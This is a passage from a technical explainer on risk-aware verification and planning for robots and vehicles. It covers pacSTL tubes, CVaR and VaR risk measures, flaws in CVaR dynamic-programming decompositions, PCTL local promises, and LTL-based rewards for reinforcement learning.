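2. Count how many fresh test runs leave the tube, and derive an upper limit ε on the probability of leaving it, with a stated confidence.
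3. For each basic condition, find the lowest and highest STL margin (robustness) anywhere in each region.
4. Combine these ranges by the usual STL rules to get one range for the whole requirement.

Any run that stays inside the tube has a robustness within the final range. If the whole range is positive, the system satisfies the requirement with probability at least 1 − ε. If the whole range is negative, the system violates it with at least that probability. If the range includes zero, the result is inconclusive. The limit covers the complete run, so engineers don't need to divide it among the steps.

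Krasowski and colleagues tested a simulated drone that had to stay below 1.5 metres, stay above 0.85 metres after the first second, and obey a rule about its speed. They used 1,500 runs to build the tube and another 1,500 to test it. The tube gave a robustness range of 0.035 to 0.131, so the drone met the requirement, with ε = 9.1%. Computing the robustness of each run directly, without a tube, gave a narrower range of 0.063 to 0.120 and a much lower ε of 2.2%.

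The tube is therefore less precise, but it can be reused. If an engineer raises the lower height limit to 0.95 metres, pacSTL can check the new limit in about 0.4 seconds without new runs. The direct method took 6.6 seconds, mostly to simulate runs. The advantage is larger for a ship that meets another vessel, because pacSTL can shift and rotate one precomputed tube to fit each encounter. Checking for a dangerous head-on approach took 82 milliseconds on average, which is fast enough for use at sea.

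The 9.1% bound is very conservative. In 150,000 further drone runs, the robustness never left the range, which by the zero-failure rule puts the true probability of leaving it below about 0.002% at 95% confidence. Part of the gap comes from the confidence level Krasowski and colleagues chose, 1 − 10⁻⁹, at which even 1,500 tests without a failure give only ε = 1.4%. The gap also arises because a run can leave the tube while its robustness stays within the range.

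pacSTL replaces the Gaussian assumption with the assumption that starting conditions and disturbances in use follow the same distribution as in the sampled runs. It also checks the system only at the sampled times, which were a quarter of a second apart for the drone. So far it can verify or monitor a controller but can't design one, so a planner that must find its own way round the van still needs a method like the chance constraints above.

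The van's chance constraint, like any other, does not account for severity, so a pass at 99 centimetres counts as the same violation as a collision. pacSTL does not account for severity either, because it bounds only how often the robustness falls outside the range.

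## Controllers compared by their worst cases: conditional value-at-risk

Suppose a vehicle in a goods yard must stay at least 4 metres from people on foot. Two controllers each break this rule in 5% of runs and keep the vehicle 4.5 metres away in the rest. When they break it, the vehicle passes at 3.9 metres under the first controller and at 1 metre under the second. Both controllers meet a requirement to keep the rule with probability at least 95%, and both fail any stricter one, so no limit on the probability can distinguish them.

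The loss is the distance by which the vehicle comes too close, with negative values when it has room to spare. At the 5% level, both controllers have a value-at-risk (VaR) of −0.5 metres. Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst 5% of runs, is 0.1 metres for the first and 3 metres for the second. At the 10% level, half of the tail consists of runs that kept the rule, with an average of 0.5 metres to spare, so the CVaRs are −0.2 and 1.25 metres. A limit of CVaR ≤ 0 at that level accepts the first controller and rejects the second.

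### The risk of a whole requirement

Lindemann and colleagues extend this comparison to any requirement in signal temporal logic (STL). A risk measure is a rule that turns a random loss into one number, such as its average, VaR or CVaR. They apply a risk measure to the negative of the whole formula's robustness. In one example, the voltage of a discharging capacitor must stay at or below 1 volt from the two-second mark onwards. The VaR at the 10% level is about −0.38, so in at least 90% of cases the voltage could be disturbed by up to about 0.38 volts without violating the requirement.

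The risk is calculated from the min-and-max score, which never overstates the exact robustness of a run that satisfies the formula. The calculated risk is therefore never too low, provided that the risk measure doesn't fall when every loss rises.

The choice of level can affect which design looks best. For their delivery robot, Lindemann and colleagues made the positions of the two forbidden regions uncertain and simulated six paths 15,000 times each. At the 10% level, the three best paths all had a VaR of about −0.25. At the 2.5% level, one of them still had a VaR of about −0.25, while the VaRs of the other two rose to about −0.09 and −0.08.

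### Four lane-keeping controllers

Their main study compares four neural networks that steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Two networks learned to imitate a conventional controller. The other two learned a control barrier function, which is positive while the car is safe and must be kept from falling below zero by the controller. One network of each type received complete information about the car's state. The other imitation network received only part of it, and the other barrier network used camera images to estimate the car's distance from its intended path.

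Each network drove a double left turn 1,000 times at 20 kilometres per hour. The car started up to 1 metre off the path and up to 0.4 radians (23 degrees) off its heading, and random noise disturbed the steering. The first rule was to stay within 2.25 metres of the path throughout. The two networks with less information kept this rule in only 36.4% and 0.5% of runs. The table compares the other two on all five rules in the study.

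| Rule | Better average | Better VaR, worst 15% | Better VaR, worst 5% | Runs that kept the rule (imitation, barrier) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within 2.25 m of the path throughout | Barrier | Imitation | Imitation | 97.5%, 86.3% |
| Stay within 2.25 m after the first 10 s | Barrier | Barrier | Barrier | 97.5%, 100% |
| Within the first 5 s, come within 1.25 m and stay there for 5 s | Imitation | Imitation | Imitation | 100%, 99.8% |
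| After 10 s, recover within 5 s from any error above 1.25 m | Nearly equal | Barrier | Barrier | 70.3%, 97.4% |
| Turn back towards the path within 2 s of straying 1.25 m | Nearly equal | Imitation | Barrier | 100%, 100% |

The ranking changes with the risk measure. On the first rule, the barrier controller does better on average but the imitation controller does better in its worst cases, and Lindemann and colleagues prefer the imitation controller. The results on the second and third rules explain the difference. The barrier controller follows the path more closely once it has settled, but sometimes goes far off it while correcting a bad start. The better choice therefore depends on how often a real car would start a metre out of position.

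The study is good evidence that an average can hide a bad tail, but weaker evidence that CVaR has an advantage over a probability. On the first rule, the proportion of runs that kept the rule, VaR and CVaR all favour the imitation controller. The last rule is the only one where a risk measure separates the controllers and the probability cannot, because both controllers always kept it. However, that rule mixes metres with radians, so its margins have no clear physical meaning. Lindemann and colleagues also reported CVaR only for the first rule, because they could not estimate it precisely enough for the others.

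### Why the tail is expensive

To estimate VaR from N runs, an engineer sorts the losses and takes a percentile. To allow for sampling error, Lindemann and colleagues raise that percentile by √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)), where 1 − δ is the confidence. With 1,000 runs and 99% confidence, this adds 5.1 percentage points, so the cutoff for the worst 15% of losses is the 90.1st percentile instead of the 85th.

For the worst 5%, the formula requires the 100.1st percentile, which doesn't exist, so the study's finite figures for that level can't have come from this formula with the stated settings. They may be close to the largest losses observed. The reversal on the last rule appears only at 5% and is therefore weak evidence. Counting failures would have worked better here. The imitation controller broke the first rule in 25 of 1,000 runs, which gives a Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 4% on its true failure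 rate, with 99% confidence.

CVaR is harder to estimate because its value depends on how large the rare losses are. The estimate is the average of the worst αN losses from N runs, so 1,000 runs leave 150 samples at the 15% level and ten at the 1% level. If a crash counts as a loss of 100, happens in one run in 1,000, and every other run has no loss, the true CVaR at 1% is 10. But a test of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of containing no crash, which gives an estimate of 0, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives at least 20.

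The confidence limit that Lindemann and colleagues use for CVaR is

estimated CVaR + (b − a) × √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αN)),

where all losses lie between a and b. For the first rule they capped the loss at 1.25 metres, which gave a range of 3.5 metres. The formula then adds 1.53 metres to every estimate at the 15% level. The imitation controller's estimate of −0.09 metres becomes a limit of 1.44, and the barrier controller's 0.29 becomes 1.82. Since no capped loss can exceed 1.25, neither limit rules anything out. Reducing the added term to a tenth of the range would take about 19,000 runs at the 15% level and 285,000 at the 1% level.

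The cap also discards some of the information that CVaR is meant to capture, since a car 4 metres off the path and a car 30 metres off it both count as a loss of 1.25. But without a cap or an assumption about the shape of the tail, no finite number of runs can put an upper limit on CVaR, because an outcome too rare to appear in the data could be arbitrarily bad.

### Four conditions for a sensible risk measure

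Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, borrow from finance the conditions that make a risk measure "coherent". To explain them, they imagine an agency that makes a robot's owner deposit enough money to cover the costs that the robot might cause. The deposit ρ(Z) is the risk of a random cost Z. It should satisfy four axioms:

1. Monotonicity: if Z never exceeds Z′, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′). A robot that costs no more than another, whatever happens, needs no larger a deposit.
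2. Translation invariance: ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c. A certain extra cost raises the deposit by exactly that amount.
3. Positive homogeneity: ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0. Changing dollars to cents only changes the units of the deposit.
4. Subadditivity: ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′). Two robots together need no more than their separate deposits.

Some popular measures fail these conditions. Roboticists often add the variance of the cost to its average, which penalises unpredictability. Suppose that in four equally likely situations one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4. The first is never worse, but its average plus variance is 3.75, against 3.44 for the second, so a robot using this measure would choose the second, which violates monotonicity.

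CVaR satisfies all four axioms, but VaR violates subadditivity. In the earlier example, two robots each had a VaR of 0, but the pair had a VaR of 10. A developer who used VaR to assess the robots separately would report no risk from either.

In 2014 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk. The case for the fourth axiom is weaker in robotics than in banking, because a bank can hold two assets separately. Majumdar and Pavone point out that a humanoid robot can't separate the cost of leaning over from the cost of looking the wrong way, and they leave open whether the axiom should apply to such tasks.

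### CVaR as the average under a worse model

CVaR can be written as a minimum over a trial threshold τ, so a planner can choose τ and the vehicle's path in the same optimisation. If the loss is convex in the path, the whole problem is convex.

CVaR also has a formula as a maximum:

CVaR(Z) = the maximum over weights ξ of E[ξZ], where 0 ≤ ξ ≤ 1/α and E[ξ] = 1.

CVaR at level α is the highest average loss an imagined opponent can cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can multiply each probability by at most 1/α and they must still sum to 1. At the 10% level, the opponent makes the 5% of bad runs ten times as likely, so they become half of all runs, and the average loss is again (3 − 0.5)/2 = 1.25 metres. The distributions the opponent can choose form the likelihood-ratio set used for the camera-guided systems, in which no event may be more than M times as likely as under the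 reference distribution, with M = 1/α. A CVaR limit at 10% therefore limits the average loss in every environment in that set, but the set excludes any condition missing from the reference, such as darkness.

*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) extends this to Markov decision processes. The opponent may change the transition probabilities at every step, but the factors by which it multiplies them may have a product of at most 1/α along any path. At the 12.5% level, the opponent can double the probability of a bad transition three times on one path, which uses up its budget. For a fixed policy, the highest average cost the opponent can cause equals the CVaR of the original cost. The next section covers further problems with controlling CVaR over several steps.

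### A wider margin from the van

In the parked-van example, a chance constraint of 1% required a margin of 1.16 metres for a Gaussian error with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The average of the worst 1% of a standard Gaussian is φ(2.326)/0.01 = 2.665, where φ is the height of the bell curve. A 1% CVaR limit therefore requires

2.665 × 0.5 = 1.33 metres.

A chance constraint of 0.385% would require the same margin. So for Gaussian errors, a CVaR limit is equivalent to a stricter chance constraint, and the choice between them makes no practical difference.

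The choice between a chance constraint and a CVaR limit matters when the tail has a different shape. The detector that is accurate to 5 centimetres in 99% of cases places the van 5 metres too far away in the other 1%. The chance constraint allows failures in that 1% of cases, so it needs no margin. The CVaR limit needs 4.97 metres, the same margin that a chance constraint needs if it must hold for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. Safaoui and colleagues note that this worst-case form of VaR is coherent, although VaR itself isn't.

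### Risk limits on single conditions

To plan a path, a controller needs conditions it can check at each moment. Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Nonholonomic Systems under Risk Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, introduced risk signal temporal logic to provide them. Each basic condition limits a risk measure, such as "the CVaR of the distance by which the robot is too close is at most 0", and the logic combines these conditions with the usual "and", "always" and "eventually".

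The logic can limit the risk at each moment but not the risk of the whole journey, which can be much higher. Suppose that at each of 100 independent steps a vehicle has a 0.1% chance of being 3 metres too close, and otherwise has 0.5 metres to spare. The CVaR at 1% for each step is 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 0.5 = −0.15 metres, so every step is within a limit of 0. But the vehicle is too close at some point in 9.5% of journeys, so the CVaR at 1% for the journey's worst moment is 3 metres.

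To build the controller in the 2020 paper, the designer first replaces each uncertain position with its mean and tightens the condition by a fixed margin, which turns the risk requirement into an ordinary STL requirement. This conversion can be exact for straight boundaries. The designer then encodes the tightened requirement in a time-varying barrier function, and the controller applies the smallest input that keeps the function positive despite a bounded disturbance. In a simulation, a wheeled robot had to reach two regions, each with probability at least 85%, and keep the CVaR of approaching two obstacles at or below 0 at the 10% level. The robot met these requirements and never took the route above one obstacle, which was too risky under the requirement. The result is a single example path with no measured failure rate.

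The paper also gives an example in which a chance constraint and a CVaR limit rank two paths differently when the obstacles' positions become less certain. The chance constraint was set at 50%, and the CVaR limit covered the worst 20%. Because the errors were Gaussian, VaR at about 8% would have given the same scores as CVaR, so the example mostly shows the effect of a stricter level.

A designer can use different risk measures for different conditions. *Reactive and Risk-Aware Control for Signal Temporal Logic* (Lindemann, Pappas and Dimarogonas, 2021) uses VaR for reaching a region and CVaR for avoiding obstacles. It also allows events that the robot can't control. For example, when a person requests help, the robot must reach a second region within 3 time units. The algorithm treats these events as an opponent's moves in a game and checks whether the robot can meet the requirement whatever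 the opponent does.

A robot can also lower its risk by improving its measurements. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) simulates a robot whose position sensor works better in lit areas. The gap between two obstacles is too narrow for the robot's initial uncertainty, so the planner sends it to a light and then through the gap. The planner found a workable path in 2.1 seconds and the best possible one in 83 seconds. An earlier method took 170 seconds and found a path with a smaller margin. The risk conditions use VaR with the Gaussian multiplier, so changing that multiplier from 2.326 to 2.665 would turn a 1% chance constraint into a 1% CVaR limit without making the problem harder.

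### What the losses are measured in

CVaR averages losses, so it makes sense only if the average of two losses is meaningful. The average of two clearances in metres often isn't. Suppose one controller in the yard passes people at 2 metres in all of its worst 5% of runs. Another passes them at 4 metres in half of its worst 5% and hits them in the other half. Both have a CVaR of 2 metres at the 5% level, but the first never hits anyone and the second hits someone in 2.5% of runs.

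A designer can correct this by converting the margin into a cost that rises steeply near contact. Lindemann and colleagues prove that their risk calculation remains conservative for any increasing conversion, and Majumdar and Pavone assume that all costs are in money. Both approaches require someone to assign a cost to an injury. That cost may be no more arbitrary than a 1% level, but it is much harder to defend in public. People can understand and debate "at most one collision in a million trips", but few could judge whether an average shortfall of 20 centimetres in the worst 1% of trips is acceptable.

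*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) compares plans without a common scale, so nobody has to state how many metres of lane departure equal one injury. Each rule has its own risk measure, threshold and measure of violation, such as the energy transferred in a collision. A rule's score is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it doesn't. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, it scores better on a more important rule. Some pairs of plans can't be ranked this way. Plans below a threshold count as equal on that rule, so the planner doesn't sacrifice comfort or speed for a negligible reduction in collision risk. A regulator would still have to choose the thresholds and the order of priority.

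Even with a good scale, a limit on CVaR allows some catastrophes. A limit of $10,000 per trip at the 1% level permits a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 million loss if all other trips cost nothing. Ten million trips would produce about ten such losses. Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and CVaR suitable for costs that vary. A requirement for the yard vehicle could therefore set a separate, much stricter probability limit on hitting anyone and apply CVaR to the near misses.

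## A flawed planning algorithm: risk limits that change over time

A CVaR limit on a whole journey applies to the total loss at the end, but a vehicle must choose its actions one at a time along the way. In 2015, Chow and colleagues published an algorithm for making these choices, and other researchers built on it for eight years. Then Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that the algorithm can return a bad policy with a good score. The error stems from a property that CVaR shares with ordinary probability limits.

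### A coin toss that reverses a ranking

Two plans begin with the toss of a fair coin. After the toss, each of two losses is equally likely:

| Plan | Losses after heads | Losses after tails |
|---|---|---|
| X | 10 or 10 | 0 or 0 |
| Y | 11 or 0 | 1 or 0 |

Suppose the planner measures risk by CVaR at the 50% level, the average of the worst half of outcomes. After heads, Y has a risk of 11 and X has a risk of 10. After tails, Y has a risk of 1 and X has a risk of 0. Y is riskier whichever way the coin falls. Before the toss, each plan has four equally likely outcomes. The worst two are 10 and 10 for X, which average 10, and 11 and 1 for Y, which average 6, so X is riskier before the toss.

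Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2012), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, call such a reversal time inconsistency. Here it happens because before the toss the "worst half" is taken from all possible outcomes, but after heads it is taken only from those still possible.

A planner that recalculates risk after the coin toss can end up with the plan it rejected. It starts with Y because Y's risk is 6 and X's is 10. It then switches to X whether the coin lands heads or tails, so its losses are exactly those of X, and its risk before the toss was actually 10.

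### A mission that plans to fail

Probability limits have the same fault. Suppose a rescue robot may fail on at most 10% of its missions, and rubble blocks the main corridor on 10% of them. The only other route uses a lot of battery, and the planner minimises battery use within the limit. The permitted plan that uses the least battery is to complete every mission on which the corridor is clear and give up at once on the others. This plan's overall failure probability is exactly 10%, but it is certain to fail once the robot has found the rubble.

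Applying the 10% limit again at that moment doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the other route fails half the time. A robot that takes it whenever rubble blocks the corridor fails on only 5% of missions, which is within the limit. But once the robot reaches the rubble, every available action fails at least half the time, so a planner that reapplies the limit there finds no acceptable plan.

### The risk level as part of the state

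A program usually solves a Markov decision process backwards, finding the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This works for the average loss because the best action from a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but when the goal is to minimize the CVaR of the total loss, the best action can depend on the agent's path to that state.

Chow and colleagues dealt with this by adding the current risk level to the state. They relied on an equation that splits the CVaR of a fixed plan among the possible next states:

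CVaR(α, now) = the maximum over weights ξ of the sum over next states s of P(s) × ξ(s) × CVaR(α × ξ(s), from s).

The weights are again the imagined opponent's moves, and a lower level means the opponent has more of its budget left. In the worst case for plan X, heads has a weight of 2 and tails has a weight of 0, so the level after heads is 100% and the total is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10. For plan Y, both weights are 1, the level stays at 50%, and the total is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6. These totals are the correct risks before the toss.

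The algorithm uses this equation to choose actions as well as to evaluate them. For every state and risk level, it stores the best value that any action can achieve. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so a program can cover it with a grid. The older alternative includes the total loss so far in the state, and that total has no natural limits. Chow and colleagues' method was also supposed to find the best policy for every starting level in a single calculation. Later papers made it faster, extended it to agents that are unsure of their environment, and used it to plan the movements of automated vehicles.

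### A computed value of 100 and a true value of 0

Hau and colleagues state their examples in returns, where higher is better. CVaR at the 50% level is then the average of the worst half of returns, and the planner tries to raise it. In one example, the agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it receives 200. In state 1 it must choose one of three actions:

| Action in state 1 | Payoff | CVaR of the whole problem at 50% |
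|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 600 with probability 3/4, −600 with probability 1/4 | 0 |
| Safe action | 0 | 0 |
| Small gamble | 400 or −100, equally likely | 50 |

(The payoffs of the large gamble follow from Hau and colleagues' results.) The small gamble is the best choice. The worst half of its outcomes averages 50, since it consists of the 25% of cases that pay −100 and another 25% that pay 200. The algorithm always chooses one of the other two actions and computes a value of 100, but the true value of both is 0.

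The 100 comes from the way the algorithm treats the opponent. Let w be the probability that the opponent gives to state 1. At a starting level of 50%, w can be anything from 0 to 1, and the risk level in state 1 is also w. At levels below 50%, the best action in state 1 is the safe one, with a CVaR of 0. At higher levels it is the large gamble, with a CVaR of 600 − 300/w. The value of the whole problem is therefore

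- 200(1 − w) when w is below 0.5
- w(600 − 300/w) + 200(1 − w) = 400w − 100 when w is 0.5 or more.

The lowest point is at w = 0.5, where both formulas give 100.

However, this calculation changes the agent's action as w changes, while a real agent in state 1 must take one action. If it takes the safe action, the worst case is w = 1, which gives 0. If it takes the large gamble, the worst case is w = 0.25, which also gives 0. The algorithm in effect lets the agent see the opponent's move before acting. It replaces the value of the best policy against its own worst case with the worst-case value when the policy can respond to the opponent, which can be higher. Hau and colleagues traced the error in several published proofs to this swap.

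A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help. At a starting level of 30%, the algorithm computes a value of about 33 and can choose the large gamble. The gamble's true value is −133, while the safe action never returns less than 0. Hau and colleagues show that raising the gamble's stakes can make the shortfall arbitrarily large, and that the failure can occur at any starting level between 0 and 1.

The equation is still correct for a fixed policy, so an engineer can catch the error by evaluating the finished policy separately, for example by simulating it. This check is worth doing because any error makes the policy look safer than it is. Godbout and Durand (2025) prove in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions in Markov Decision Processes* that the computed value is never worse than the true one.

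### Why the levels conflict

Godbout and Durand also explain when the computed value is right. It is right exactly when one can assign a risk level to every point on every path so that three conditions hold:

1. The level at the end of each path equals the starting level times the weight that the true worst case gives to that path.
2. At each step, the levels of the possible next states average to the current level.
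3. In each state, the action the policy prescribes for the assigned level is the action the agent actually takes.

The safe action in the example fails this test. The worst half of its outcomes consists of all the visits to state 1, so the first two conditions require a level of 100% in that state. But the algorithm's policy takes the safe action only at levels up to 50%, and at 100% it would take the large gamble.

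A policy that ignores the risk level always meets the third condition, so the equation works for such policies. Some policies that use the level also meet it, such as one that takes the small gamble at levels of 50% and above and the safe action below that. Its computed and true values are both 50. The algorithm does not choose this policy because the faulty one has a higher computed value.

The second result in the paper is more damaging, because it applies to any algorithm that looks for a single policy of this form. The best action in state 1 is the safe one at a starting level of 25%, the small gamble at 50% and the large gamble at 75%. In each case, the level on reaching state 1 is the share of its outcomes that belong to the worst part of the whole distribution:

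- At 25% with the safe action, the worst quarter of all outcomes is half of the visits to state 1.
- At 50% with the small gamble, the worst half includes the visits that pay −100, again half of them.
- At 75% with the large gamble, the worst three quarters include every loss of 600 and a third of the wins, which together make up half of the visits.

The agent therefore always arrives in state 1 at a level of 50%, and the policy would have to prescribe three different actions for the same state and level. No deterministic policy can do this, so the promised single policy for every starting level is impossible. Godbout and Durand recommend a separate policy for each starting level. They leave open whether the risk-level method can always find the best policy for a single level.

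### Risk measures applied at every step

One remedy is to change the requirement. The CVaR of the total loss is a static risk measure, which means that it applies once, to the whole journey. A nested risk measure applies at every step to the loss at that step plus the risk of everything that follows:

ρ(Z₁ + ρ(Z₂ + ρ(Z₃ + …))).

For the coin toss, the nested risk is 10 for X and 11 for Y, so Y is riskier both before and after the toss. Ordinary dynamic programming also works with nested risk, without adding anything to the state. *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures* (Tamar, Chow and colleagues, 2015) developed learning methods for both static and nested measures, but these methods aim only for a policy that small changes can't improve.

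The drawback is that a nested risk is hard to interpret. Suppose a journey has ten independent stages, each with a 1% chance of damage that costs 1. The static CVaR at the 1% level, which is the average cost of the worst 1% of journeys, is about 1.4. The nested CVaR at the same level is 10, the cost of a journey with damage at every stage, even though such a journey has a probability of only 10^−20. The nested value is higher because the opponent gets a new budget at every stage, whereas under the static measure it has one budget for the whole journey. Managers who spoke to Iancu and colleagues felt that nested measures could be "overly conservative".

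But nesting doesn't always raise the estimate. Suppose heads leads to a loss of 100 with probability 1/4 and otherwise to no loss, while tails leads to a certain loss of 60. At the 50% level, the static CVaR is 70 and the nested one is 60. So a designer can't assume that a nested limit is safer than a static one. Iancu and colleagues show that checking whether one measure always exceeds the other is NP-hard in general, though some cases with CVaR are easier.

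### Keeping the original limit

An agent can also keep the limit on the whole journey and track its accumulated loss. This method uses the definition of CVaR with a trial threshold τ. For returns, CVaR is the highest value over τ of

τ − (average shortfall below τ)/α.

Once τ is fixed, minimising the average shortfall is an ordinary planning problem if the state includes the return so far. The program solves it for many values of τ and keeps the best. In the three-action example, with τ = 200, the average shortfall is 100 for the large gamble, 100 for the safe action and 75 for the small gamble. The program chooses the small gamble and computes 200 − 75/0.5 = 50, which is correct. Hau and colleagues confirm that their counterexamples don't affect this method. However, the extra variable can make the problem very large, and each starting level needs a separate calculation.

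The simplest remedy is to choose a plan at the start and never recalculate it. In the coin example, the agent keeps Y after heads, although X now looks better, and its risk before the toss remains 6. But the plan has to cover every possible history, and a mission with thirty yes-or-no events has about a billion histories. Tracking the accumulated loss shortens the plan, because for CVaR the agent needs to remember only the current state, the threshold and the loss so far.

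Commitment also prevents the agent from using information missing from the model. If the rescue robot's operators learn that survivors are trapped behind the rubble, they will want to override a plan in which the robot gives up there. If they do, the mission's failure probability will differ from the one they approved.

### Local limits for PCTL requirements

With a probability limit, a planner can update the risk budget as the agent moves without the error in the CVaR algorithm. Hau and colleagues prove that this approach works for value-at-risk, where the planner, not an opponent, divides the risk level among the next states. The planner also chooses the actions, so the order of the two choices doesn't matter.

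Ohlmann and colleagues do something similar for requirements in PCTL. Their method gives each state a promised probability for every probability limit in the requirement. If a robot must avoid a danger until it reaches its goal, the promise is 0 in a dangerous state and can be 1 at the goal. Elsewhere it can be no higher than the average of the promises in the next states, weighted by how likely each state is. For example, a promise of 0.9 is acceptable if two equally likely next states have promises of 0.8 and 1. They prove that if every state the robot can reach obeys these local rules, the whole requirement holds.

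The local rules alone still allow the rescue robot to give up. It can start with a promise of 0.9 and carry a promise of 1 when the corridor is clear and 0 when it finds rubble. Ruling this out takes a nested formula that sets a new limit in every state the robot reaches, such as

P≥p[G P≥0.6[avoid the danger until the goal]].

This means that, with probability at least p, the robot always stays in positions from which it has at least a 60% chance of avoiding the danger until it reaches the goal. In most problems p has to be below 1. A robot that has already met the danger has no chance of avoiding it, so p = 1 would again require the robot never to fail.

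The nested formula can favour a different policy from the one a simple limit favours. Ohlmann and colleagues tested it on a simulated robot that crosses a slippery floor with unsafe edges. On one map, the best policy under the nested formula used the right-hand corridor. The average risk of reaching an unsafe edge was higher there than in the left-hand corridor, but the robot was less likely to get into a high-risk position. In a smaller example, the policy that avoided the danger most often did so in 75% of runs, but it stayed within acceptable positions in only half of its runs. Another policy stayed within them in two thirds.

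The method is far from practical use. A promise can be any number between 0 and 1, so the enlarged problem has infinitely many states. The algorithm handles this by building up finite sets of achievable promises round by round. It covers only part of PCTL, without the "or" and "next" operators, and it is guaranteed to find a solution only if one exists that also meets slightly stricter limits. The two test maps had 49 and 90 squares.

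### Is inconsistency an error?

Iancu and colleagues note that theorists have criticised time inconsistency as typical of irrational behaviour. The coin example supports this criticism, since a planner that keeps recalculating at the 50% level ends up with a plan it had earlier rated worse. But its mistake is using the same level after the toss. The first calculation covers all tosses and the second covers only heads, so they have different reference distributions, and there is no particular reason to apply a limit chosen for one to the other.

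A limit on the probability of failure over a whole mission also limits how often an agent can get into a bad position. Suppose the agent fails on a fraction f of missions and, with probability r, reaches a position from which it fails with probability at least c. Then f is at least r × c, so r is at most f/c. Under a 10% limit, at most 20% of missions can reach a position where failure is at least 50% likely, and at most 10% can reach one where failure is certain.

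Whether this is good enough depends on who bears the risk. For a company that loses a parcel on each failed delivery, a 10% failure rate costs the same whether the failures are spread evenly or all happen on one blocked road. For the people behind the rubble, a plan that never tries to reach them is unacceptable, however well it does on average across other buildings. The FAA similarly refuses to average a landing fault over a ten-hour flight.

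I would therefore accept inconsistency in a mission limit when the agent keeps to its plan and the same people bear the risk in every branch. Otherwise the requirement needs a second limit. For example, it could allow at most 1% of missions to fail and at most 2% to ever reach a position from which failure is at least 40% likely. The first limit alone would allow up to 2.5% of missions to reach such a position.

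## An agent trained to satisfy a temporal-logic goal

Unlike the planners in the previous section, a reinforcement learning agent doesn't know the transition probabilities of its environment. It tries actions in a Markov decision process (MDP), observes the next state and a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy to collect more reward. Designers usually write the reward by hand, and a small mistake in it can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. Some researchers therefore derive the reward from a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL).

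LTL has the same path operators as PCTL, such as "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), but no probability limits. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite path. The agent's objective is to maximise the satisfaction probability, the probability that its path makes the formula true.

Suppose a patrol robot must keep visiting places A and B forever and never enter C. In LTL this is

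G F A and G F B and G not C.

"G F A" means that at every moment a visit to A is still to come, so the robot visits A infinitely often.

### From a formula to a reward

In the corridor between A and B, the right direction depends on which place the robot visited last, so its position alone is not enough to choose an action. The standard construction adds the missing memory with an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads the label of each place the robot enters:

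| State of the automaton | Robot enters A | Robot enters B | Robot enters C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs A | Change to "needs B" | No change | Change to "failed" |
| Needs B | No change | Change to "needs A" (accepting) | Change to "failed" |
| Failed | No change | No change | No change |

The accepting transition completes a round. A path satisfies the formula exactly when it contains infinitely many accepting transitions. This requirement is called the Büchi condition. Programs can build such automata from any LTL formula. The automaton runs alongside the environment, and the agent treats the pair (place, automaton state) as its state. A yard with 25 places and an automaton with three states give 75 pairs. A policy that depends only on the pair can achieve the highest possible probability of satisfying the formula.

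Some formulas, such as "eventually stay in A forever" (F G A), need an extra action in the automaton. Under this formula, the robot may leave A any finite number of times, and no observation shows that a departure was the last. By taking the extra action, the agent in effect declares that it will never leave A again, and leaving A afterward counts as failure. An agent that does this too early fails that training run but can choose better in the next one.

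### Rewards that favour the wrong policy

The obvious reward is 1 for every accepting transition. Suppose the patrol robot has three routes:

- The long loop takes 10 steps per round and never leads into C.
- The gate leads to a safe track on which a round takes 2 steps, but the robot has a 20% chance of falling into C as it passes through.
- The slippery loop also takes 2 steps per round, with a 1% chance of sliding into C on each round.

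Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, so that a reward k steps ahead counts only γ^k times its value, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the routes compare as follows:

| Route | Satisfaction probability | Discounted reward | Long-run average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long loop | 1 | 9.5 | 0.1 |
| Gate | 0.8 | 39.4 | 0.4 |
| Slippery loop | 0 | 32.7 | 0 |

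The long loop is the only route certain to satisfy the formula, but it has the lowest discounted reward. Even the slippery loop, on which the robot is certain to enter C eventually, scores more than three times as high. Raising γ to 0.999 puts the long loop ahead of the slippery one (99 against 82). No discount factor puts the long loop ahead of the gate, because the reward, unlike the formula, depends on how often the robot completes a round. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with four cells, in which an agent that maximises average reward takes a gamble whenever the gamble succeeds more than half the time, although another action satisfies the goal with certainty.

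They also found a fault in a 2014 scheme that rewards good transitions and penalises bad ones. If a formula offers two ways to succeed, the designer has to pick one to reward. In their example, the goal is to settle in either of two safe rooms. The agent's first move takes it to one of the rooms at random, and it should then stay there. If the designer rewards only one room, an agent that lands in the other leaves it and may end up in a forbidden cell. When both rooms are equally likely, the agent satisfies the formula with probability only 2/3, though it could have done so with probability 1.

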